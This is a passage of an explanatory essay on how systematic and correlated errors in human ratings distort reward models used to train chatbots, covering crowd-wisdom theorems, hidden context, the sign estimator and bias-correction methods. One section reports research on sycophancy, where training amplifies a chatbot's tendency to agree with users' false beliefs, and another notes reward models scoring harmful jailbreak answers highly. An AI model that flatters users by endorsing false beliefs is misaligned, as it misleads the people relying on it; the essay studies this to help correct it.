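|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 |

The first hundred people remove about two thirds of the error, and the next 9,900 remove almost nothing. However many people the company asks, the squared error cannot fall below b² + ρs², which is 25 + 20 = 45 here. With a correlation of only 0.05, averaging over 10,000 people reduces the individual errors no more than averaging over 20 independent people would.

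The company could reduce the part of the error that comes from ρ by surveying people at different times. Ten large surveys in ten different months, each with its own news, would reduce the typical error to about 5.2. They would not reduce *b*, because people would exaggerate their liking for criticism every month.

### Errors that cancel for the group but not for the person

A bias can be systematic for one person and still cancel out when averaged across a group. Suppose four people tell an assistant how many reminders they would like each week.

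| | Dan | Eve | Femi | Grace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Answers with personal biases | 7 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Answers with a shared bias as well | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, Dan and Femi ask for three reminders too many, and Eve and Grace ask for three too few. A company that wanted one setting for everybody could average these requests and get seven, which is also the average of what the four people want. An assistant that gave each person what they asked for would be wrong about all four, and recruiting a thousand more people would not help. In the third row, everyone also asks for two fewer reminders so as not to seem forgetful, which makes the average two too low.

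Averaging can therefore produce a good preference profile of a group even when the profile of each member is bad. Forecasts of crowdfunding results from brain activity have the same limitation.

### The case for crowds

A crowd's combined guess can be very accurate when people's errors differ. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported on a competition at a fair where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. According to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), nobody guessed it exactly and many guesses were far too high or too low, but the median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

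In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason to trust crowds. His theorem applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows.

A majority can be right much more often than each voter is. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. Voters who are right only 51 per cent of the time also reach 98 per cent if there are 10,001 of them. A company with millions of individually unreliable ratings might therefore conclude that the errors in them don't matter.

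But the theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time. When voters differ in accuracy, the majority can also be less accurate than the best voter. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. A company could try to keep only its best raters, but it would need to know who they are. In the PluriHarms data, dropping the less consistent raters changed some of the harm verdicts, but this did not show that the new verdicts were better.

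Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists influences that make voters err together, such as shared evidence, a shared language and a hot room. Jurors who all hear the same convincing liar tend to make the same mistake, whether or not they discuss the case.

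The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Suppose the shared evidence is good on 80 per cent of questions, where each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and misleading on the other 20 per cent, where each has a 30 per cent chance. A single voter is right 62 per cent of the time. As the crowd grows, its accuracy rises towards 80 per cent but no higher, because adding people doesn't improve the evidence they share, and a huge crowd is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading questions.

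All these theorems also assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. "Does this reply contain a factual error?" has such an answer, but "Which reply do you prefer?" has one for the group only if we define what the group's answer means. If it means the reply most people prefer, a vote can identify it, apart from errors in how people report their preferences. If it means the reply that would be best for people, the raters may be answering a different question from the one the company is asking.

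### A shared intuition that misleads a crowd

A sensible crowd can be wrong about a simple fact. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that when 33 people at MIT had to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes. The capital is Harrisburg. They probably knew that Philadelphia was a large, historic city and knew nothing to suggest that it wasn't the capital. Surveying more people like them would only have made a wrong majority more likely.

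Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because people on the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues suggest also asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Someone who has never heard of Harrisburg expects nearly everyone to say yes. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital also knows that many people don't, so she too expects many yes votes. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

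The predictions contain information that votes and confidence do not. The proof uses two imaginary questions on which people reason perfectly from what they know. In the table, everyone knows the percentages in the first two rows but not which of them applies.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if it were the capital | 95% | 67% |
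| Yes votes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, but the correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. People's predictions of the vote distinguish the two questions, because a 67 per cent yes vote is lower than people expected for Philadelphia and higher than they expected for Columbia.

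Real people do not reason perfectly, but the method still worked fairly well. Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. On most general knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the method had little opportunity to overturn a majority.

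Voting can make a shared bias worse, as it did with the art prices. Professionals, most of them gallery managers, judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of saying yes, but the majority verdict was right only 10 per cent of the time. Expensive works are rare, so someone who is unsure can reasonably guess that a work is cheap. But a vote counts this same background knowledge once for every person who uses it. The surprisingly popular method removed the bias by, in effect, requiring only about 25 per cent of the votes for a verdict of "expensive".

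The method could help with some of the ratings that AI developers collect. If a chatbot's answer is fluent but wrong, the few raters who spot the mistake may well expect most others to miss it. But developers often want a ranking of several answers. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so few people could predict how popular each would be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings using only partial votes and predictions.

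The method is much less useful for preferences. If more people like liquorice than anyone predicted, this shows that people underestimate its popularity, not that it is better than chocolate. The method also needs some people who know better than the majority, so it could not correct a mistake that everyone made.

### Why averaging choices is not averaging preferences

Even without any shared bias, a crowd's choices can point the wrong way. Suppose 60 per cent of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of reward, and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 4. If they all follow the Boltzmann model with β at 1, the first group picks A 88.1 per cent of the time and the second picks it 1.8 per cent of the time. Overall,

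P(A over B) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

So A wins 53.6 per cent of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted as if everyone had the same preferences scores A about 0.14 higher than B. But A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B gives people more of what they want on average.

Once a preference is strong, strengthening it barely changes a person's choices. Someone who prefers B by 4 already picks it 98 per cent of the time. If she preferred it by 40, her rate of picking it could rise by at most 2 percentage points.

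The claim that we should want the highest average is a normative assumption. Giving strong preferences more weight protects a minority with a great deal at stake, but it also gives more influence to fanatics. Assuming that β is the same for everyone also creates a measurement problem, because it makes a careful person with mild preferences look like someone who cares a lot.

#### Hidden context and the Borda count

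The reward model goes wrong in this example because its data don't show which group each rater belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's data. It could be who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions she was following.

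They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay their fees. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users and 10 to the rest. On average it is worth 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

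The researchers prove that, with hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For a chatbot's answer, the equivalent is how often people would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

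The Borda count can favour an option that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
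| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries narrowly win the most comparisons, though they have the lowest average reward. Two thirds of users would be much happier with one of the extremes.

The result can also depend on which alternatives raters see. In another of their examples, half of users give three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. Training correctly favours it when the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the answers in the comparisons, but favours the first when the third makes up 4 per cent, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

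The researchers used a real survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They treated the four answers as options and estimated their rewards for each political group. The third answer ranked first by Borda count, although it was every group's second or third favourite, while "not at all likely" ranked first by average reward. This shows that the discrepancy can arise with realistic patterns of disagreement. But saying how likely you are to consider buying a car is not the same as choosing between two things you might want, so we can't use the survey to estimate how often chatbot training goes wrong.

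Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training does rank options by average utility when the disagreements about each option are independent and follow the same distribution, provided that distribution is reasonably well behaved. These conditions may roughly hold for small differences in taste, but they fail in the Pell Grant example, where a few people care enormously about one piece of information and there is little disagreement about the rest.

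Their case study shows that hidden context can also make a chatbot less safe. They used a public collection of comparisons in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves had no information about which standard applied to which pair. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful.

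They then trained models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that raters may have judged by different standards. When one of these models ranked answers by the bottom of the range, it preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model. This cautious rule avoids answers that some raters would strongly object to, but it does not recover the average preference, and it could make a chatbot avoid things that a minority badly needs.

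### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain the problem by showing that, in a simplified setting, the standard method weights people by how unpredictable their choices are. If one person picks A 88 per cent of the time, the variance of their choices is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. If another picks B 98 per cent of the time, the variance is about 0.02. On this pair, the second person would have about a sixth of the first person's weight, although she cares twice as much.

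The standard method fits the reward function to the proportion of people who chose each option. Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the reward function whose rankings agree with as many of the individual choices as possible. It is designed only to get the order right, regardless of how large each majority is.

Aouad and colleagues prove that this gives the same order as average utility if preferences are symmetric around their average. Suppose half of users prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 4. Users then prefer B by 1 on average, and each group is 3 units from that average. B wins 55 per cent of the comparisons, so B ranks first by majority as well as by average. The standard method can still go wrong when preferences are symmetric, because it must fit one reward function to many pairs and gives less weight to people with strong preferences.

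But preferences may not be symmetric. In the original example, the 60 per cent who prefer A are 2.4 units from the average and the 40 per cent who prefer B are 3.6 units from it. A still wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks A first and would fail the low-income students in the same way.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated people whose preferences they had calibrated to real users but had not made symmetric. The method reduced disagreement with the average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of average preference from 63 to 41 degrees, where 0 is a perfect estimate and 90 is an unrelated one. This is a useful gain from a small change to the training procedure, but 41 degrees is still a large error, and we do not know how well the method would work with real raters.

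### Why it helps to know who the raters are

Better fitting cannot fully solve this problem if the comparisons are anonymous. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.14 would produce the same 53.6 per cent of choices for A as the divided population did. Average utility is higher for A in the uniform population and for B in the divided one, so no method could get both right from these data.

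Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Suppose everyone prefers A by 1. The average would still be 1 if one person in 100 preferred A by 100 and the rest didn't care, but A would then win only 50.5 per cent of the comparisons. If one person in 1,000 preferred A by 1,000, it would win 50.05 per cent. We could do the same with a population that prefers B. As the people who care become rarer and their preferences stronger, the population's choices look more like coin tosses, whichever option is preferred on average.

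Asking the same person more than once can help. In the divided population, someone who judged A and B on two occasions would give the same answer 86 per cent of the time, because most people have a clear favourite. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, their two answers would match only 50 per cent of the time. A developer who knew which answers came from the same person could therefore tell the two populations apart, even without knowing anyone's name.

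Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements from the same user to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and make an approximate correction for this variation in training. The average can be learned exactly if every type of user gives feedback on every comparison. But methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, can then use only the comparisons on which all types agree, which discards most of the data when people disagree a lot. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more computation.

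They also give a reason for aiming at the average. Choices cannot reveal a constant added to all of one person's rewards. A rule such as "do the best for whoever is worst off" depends on these constants, because they affect who counts as worst off. The average ranks the options in the same order whatever the constants are. This is a good argument about what comparisons can measure, but it does not show that the average is fair.

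Some systems already use information about raters. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes its model, which is roughly

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's slant) + noise

Suppose 70 per cent of raters are on one side of politics. They rate a slanted note +1 and everyone else rates it −1, so it averages 0.4. Everyone rates a fair note 0.3. Simple averaging would rank the slanted note higher. The model attributes the slanted note's ratings to its slant and gives it a quality of 0, so the fair note ranks higher, at 0.3. The model infers people's leanings from how they rate many notes, so it needs a record of which ratings came from the same person.

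This corrects for biases that divide the raters, but not for biases they share. If people on both sides find confidently worded notes more convincing, those notes will still score higher than their quality warrants.

### Raters who like chatbots to agree

Raters on both sides may share a bias towards agreement. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false belief instead of correcting it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this tendency passes from raters to the chatbot.

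A reward model can learn to favour agreement with users from comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, the model learns to score it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Recruiting raters with a balance of political views would not necessarily help, because the bias is towards whatever the user seems to think, which can be conservative in one conversation and progressive in the next.

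Training then amplifies the bias. In the idealised version of RLHF that the researchers analyse, the odds that the chatbot agrees change as follows, if all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(optimisation pressure × reward gap)

Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores and away from its original behaviour. Suppose the chatbot agreed with false beliefs 30 per cent of the time before this training.

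| Optimisation pressure | How often the chatbot agrees with a false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

Raters who only slightly favoured agreement could therefore produce a chatbot that usually agrees. The same pressure would make it agree less often if they slightly favoured correction.

Variation in the quality of real answers complicates this. The size of raters' preferences also matters, as well as their direction. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. Under strong optimisation, however, a few agreeing answers with unusually high scores can matter more than the average.

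Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

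This is strong evidence that a tilt in the reward model affects what the chatbot does, but weaker evidence that the tilt comes from raters. A reward model could also score a false answer higher because it lacks the information to identify the true one. Shapira and colleagues cite separate work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

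Raters might favour agreement with the user because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes would be most common when people rate answers to their own questions, as they did for the PRISM data. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect a chatbot trained on such ratings to be more sycophantic than one trained on ratings by other people, though they have not tested this.

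They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 30 per cent. They prove that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. But the penalty requires a program that can recognise false beliefs and tell when an answer endorses them, and training may teach the chatbot to exploit that program's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the chatbot had at the start.

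### Working conditions that affect many raters together

People may have a stable preference for answers that agree with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could produce another shared bias. Many people who label data for AI companies work long hours for low pay, and some spend those hours reading about abuse, violence and suicide. They hypothesise that sustained distress makes raters favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user, even when advice or a referral to professional help would be better.

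Suppose raters are under strain for 20 per cent of their judgements, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. Across all judgements, the comforting answer gains 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If it would otherwise have won half the time, it now wins 53 per cent, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher. This shift corresponds to *b* in the error formula. Adding more raters would not remove it, even if their errors were independent.

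Shared conditions also create a correlation between raters, which does a different kind of damage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of people in the same group. By the same algebra that produces the ρ term, the number of independent raters they are worth is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

The correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the 3-point shift. It could make the shift harder to notice, because companies often check ratings by seeing whether raters agree, and people who are distressed in the same way may agree very well.

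All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested their hypothesis, and nobody has measured the correlation between RLHF raters who share working conditions. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, not from people who compare chatbots' answers. Some workers may do both kinds of work and carry the effects from one to the other, or the comparisons themselves may be distressing. Public information does not show how often either happens.

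The hypothesis makes five predictions that could turn out to be false. The most direct is that the more distressing material a rater has seen, the more she should prefer validating answers. The other four concern chatbots. Those trained on affected ratings should be especially validating when users are distressed or lonely, but not when users ask neutral questions. Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on the same distressing subjects. Affected chatbots should also take longer to move from sympathy to advice, and they should be less likely to give a standard refusal when someone hints at suicide.

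Evidence for the last four would not settle the matter, because a company might have made its chatbot warm on purpose. Evidence for the first would require records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies and their contractors have. Even with those records, the results could be misleading if raters who see more distressing material also compare different pairs of answers. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning raters to different amounts of distressing material and then giving them all the same comparisons, though it would need a good reason to expose anyone to more of that material than the job requires.

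## Detecting and correcting systematic error

A systematic error is easiest to detect when we know that something should make no difference. Suppose a language model compares pairs of chatbot answers and picks answer A 70 per cent of the time when A comes first but 40 per cent when A comes second. Order has nothing to do with quality, so we can show the model every pair in both orders and use the average, 55 per cent. Anchoring vignettes and forced failures also rely on something researchers already know, because the researchers chose the replies or the outcomes.

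We usually don't know what the measurement should have been. To correct it, we have to add something to the data, such as labels we trust more or an assumption about how people go wrong, and we can't use the data to check whether that addition is right.

### Checking a small sample against trusted labels

Suppose a company uses a language model to score 10,000 chatbot answers for helpfulness, from 0 to 100, and the average is 70. People the company trusts also score 200 of these answers, chosen at random. On those 200, the model's scores average 6 points higher than the people's, so the company corrects its estimate to 70 − 6 = 64.

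Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample. If the differences between the model and the people have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the correction is 20/√200, or about 1.4. The 10,000 scores add very little uncertainty. The company can report 64, plus or minus about 3.

The company could have ignored the model and averaged the 200 trusted scores. If those have a standard deviation of 30, their average has a standard error of 2.1, so using the model as well is more precise. But if the model's scores vary as much as the people's do, including them helps only when the two sets of scores have a correlation above 0.5. Below that, the company would do better to ignore the model or give its scores less weight.

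Subtracting 6 points from every score corrects the average but not the individual scores. Suppose half the answers are long, and the model scores those 20 points too high and the short ones 8 points too low. After the correction, the long answers still score 14 points too high, and the short ones now score 14 points too low. A chatbot trained on these scores would still learn to pad its answers.

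Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid this problem by correcting the training itself. They trace the basic idea to survey statistics from the 1970s. Their method needs many pairs of answers that an AI has labelled with its preference, and a smaller number with trusted labels. The AI labels the trusted pairs too, so each of those has two labels. Training normally looks for the chatbot with the lowest penalty, which measures how badly the chatbot fits the labels. Xia and colleagues use

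corrected penalty = penalty on AI-labelled pairs − (penalty on trusted pairs using AI labels − penalty on trusted pairs using trusted labels)

The numbers in this table are invented, for an AI that likes long answers too much.

| | Chatbot that pads | Chatbot that is brief |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on AI-labelled pairs | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Penalty on trusted pairs, AI labels | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Penalty on trusted pairs, trusted labels | 0.70 | 0.58 |
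| Corrected penalty | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The AI's labels favour the chatbot that pads, but after the correction the brief one has the lower penalty.

The trusted pairs may come from an older collection with different kinds of answers. Xia and colleagues therefore weight the trusted pairs, so that a kind of pair twice as common among the AI-labelled pairs as among the trusted ones counts double. Weighting cannot help with a kind of answer that never appears among the trusted pairs.

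Xia and colleagues tested the method on AI labels that they had deliberately biased. In one test, a fifth of the pairs of summaries had trusted labels, and the AI favoured longer summaries, agreeing with the trusted labels only 63 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained on a simple mixture of both kinds of label beat the reference summaries in 71.8 per cent of comparisons, and the corrected method raised this to 74.6 per cent. Training on trusted labels for every pair gave 81.6 per cent, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. When the task was to complete film reviews, the correction closed more than half of the gap. They report only one trained chatbot for each method, so luck may explain some of the differences.

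For summaries, the trusted labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and none of these tests used trusted labels from people. The tests therefore show that the method can bring a chatbot closer to the standard of whichever source the developer trusts, but this does not guarantee that the chatbot will meet anyone else's standard. With a different version of the method, the share of comparisons won rose from 65.6 to 69.8 per cent when Haiku was the judge. When the judge was a GPT model that was not used in training, the share went from 67.7 to 67.0 per cent, a fall small enough to be chance.

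With human labels, the method corrects towards what the trusted raters would have said. If those raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, the corrected chatbot will learn that preference. Likewise, the company's 64 is an estimate of the average score its trusted raters would have given all 10,000 answers. The 200 comparisons cannot show whether those raters were right.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

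A developer without trusted labels could ask a language model which ratings look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start with ordinary comparisons between answers. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. Instead of using the same β for every choice in the Boltzmann model, they then set

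β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05. When β is that low, the reward model treats the choice as almost random and so learns little from it.

One example is a puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

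Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right one. If β is 1 for all four, the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 units higher. If the judge gives the three wrong choices a *D* of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, the one choice outweighs the other three, and the reward model scores the right answer about 2.6 units higher.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, one with about 29,000 questions and the other with 205. They simulated biased ratings rather than using human raters, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, and then trained a language model on these ratings.

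Before this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time on the larger collection. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced that to 1.8 per cent, while adjusting β raised it to 67.6 per cent. Adjusting β also helped when the biased answer won half the ratings (82.7 per cent correct, compared with 47.9) and when it won five out of six (53.5 per cent, compared with 1.8). Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. The results for the smaller collection were in the same direction but came from only 21 test questions.

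These are large improvements, but the judge could already pick out the biased answer 82 per cent of the time when given the biased and unbiased answers to a question from the larger collection. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the judge's scores were in the wrong direction, and reversed those scores. They chose θ and *k* using questions whose correct answers they knew.

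The gains depended heavily on how often the judge detected the bias. Adjusting β raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time. The method seems to work mainly by passing the judge's knowledge on to the model being trained. Horter and colleagues compared it with fixed and random values of β, but a harder test would be to compare it with ignoring the raters and training on the judge's own picks.

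They also simulated a worse judge by adding noise to its scores until it was right only 57 per cent of the time. By their calculation, the adjusted weights would still do slightly more good than harm, but they did not train a model with them.

Relying on a judge is reasonable for the Linda problem, because logic determines the right answer. It is much riskier for preferences. Suppose a woman always finishes films she has paid for, even boring ones. A judge might attribute this to the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. But she may simply like to know how stories end. If the judge lowers β for her choices, it assumes something about what she wants without any evidence that she would agree.

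Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have repeatedly found people to be less rational. This restriction is sensible, but it does not answer the question about the film. Experiments can show that sunk costs influence many people without showing that sunk costs explain what this woman did.

### Learning the planner from data

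We could try to learn people's biases from their behaviour instead of relying on a judge's idea of bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which turns a person's reward function into behaviour. They had to add assumptions because, without limits on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour.

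They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also assumed they knew what the person wanted in some of those tasks. They took 7,000 tasks with known rewards and adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour. Then they froze the network and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 new tasks until the network's behaviour matched the person's.

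In the other version, they knew none of the rewards but assumed the person was close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and their estimates of the rewards together to fit what the person did. They hoped the network would learn her biases without moving too far from good planning.

All the people were simulated and moved around small grids. Some were impatient or short-sighted, and others were too confident or too cautious about whether their moves would succeed. To score each method, Shah and colleagues gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The table shows averages for methods that all used a neural network as the planner.

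| What the method assumed about people | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| They plan the same way in each task, and we know some of their rewards | 89.5% |
| They plan the same way in each task, and they are close to rational | 86.4% |
| They plan the same way in each task | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one. Without any assumption about rewards or rationality (last row), the network and the rewards together can fit the behaviour well, but the rewards are useless.

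The network was also an imperfect planner. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Even for people who were impatient but made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored their impatience reached 96 to 97 per cent, while the best learned planner reached about 91. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9 per cent across all the simulated people, including those who chose erratically.

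The method requires knowing some rewards, which is hard with real people. In a 2020 interview with Shah, the podcaster Daniel Filan mentioned a technique from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning, so someone who cares only about the prize should value them twice as much as one. But she may plan differently for lottery tickets than for chocolate. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. We can't check this for tasks where we don't know what she wants, which are the tasks we need the method for.

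By the time Filan interviewed him, Shah doubted that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He had also come to see the Boltzmann model as a fairly reasonable default, despite its trouble with systematic mistakes, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of possible planners by assuming that people are "resource-rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, habits exist because planning every action would take too much effort. A system that assumed this could give more weight to choices people made after long thought. It could also dismiss the idea that the coffee drinker wants tea and plans carefully to avoid it, since that would be a poor use of his effort.

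Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this assumption may get around the problem of identifying preferences, but they do not prove that it does. It would not settle every case. When the man orders his evening coffee without thinking, he may be sensibly avoiding the effort of deciding, or he may be making the same mistake every night.

### When signals check one another

Another way to look for errors is to compare different kinds of signal from the same person. If two signals measure the same preference on the same scale, subtracting one from the other removes the preference:

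difference between signals = difference between their systematic errors + random error

A persistent difference between two signals shows that at least one is biased, but not which one. If there is no difference, both may be accurate, or both may have the same bias.

In the earlier example, a woman's reflective wish for sweets is 40 out of 100. Suppose temptation affects what she buys, embarrassment affects what she tells her doctor, and a company has trained a brain decoder on people's statements.

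| Signal | Systematic error | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | +20 | 60 |
| What she tells her doctor | −15 | 25 |
| Decoder trained on statements | −15 | 25 |

Two of the three signals agree on 25, but only because the decoder learned the bias that embarrassment had introduced into its training data. If the company had trained it on purchases instead, two of the three would have agreed on 60. Counting how many signals agree is no use unless we know the source of each signal's errors.

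Signals are most useful for checking one another when their errors have different causes. Ordering food a week ahead removes most of the woman's temptation, and an anonymous questionnaire gives her less reason to be embarrassed. If both give about 40, we would struggle to think of one bias that explains the agreement. The brain recordings that forecast sales passed a similar test, because the volunteers' embarrassment could not have affected what thousands of strangers bought.

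But some errors affect almost everything a person does. If the woman wrongly believes that a sugary cereal is healthy, she will buy it and recommend it to her friends, and her brain may respond to the cereal as it does to healthy food. In the trial with the cartoon elf, false beliefs seemed to affect every kind of feedback. To detect such an error, we need information about the world, such as how much sugar is in the cereal.

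Two signals can also disagree when both are correct, because one may reflect what a person enjoys eating and the other how she would like to eat. Averaging them would then measure neither her enjoyment nor how she would like to eat.

#### Choosing the question a person answers best

A system that can ask for evidence could choose the kind a person gives most accurately. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied three kinds: demonstrating a task, comparing two ways of doing it, and pressing a stop button when a robot should go no further. A person might give one kind accurately and another poorly, so assuming the same β for all three could be a mistake.

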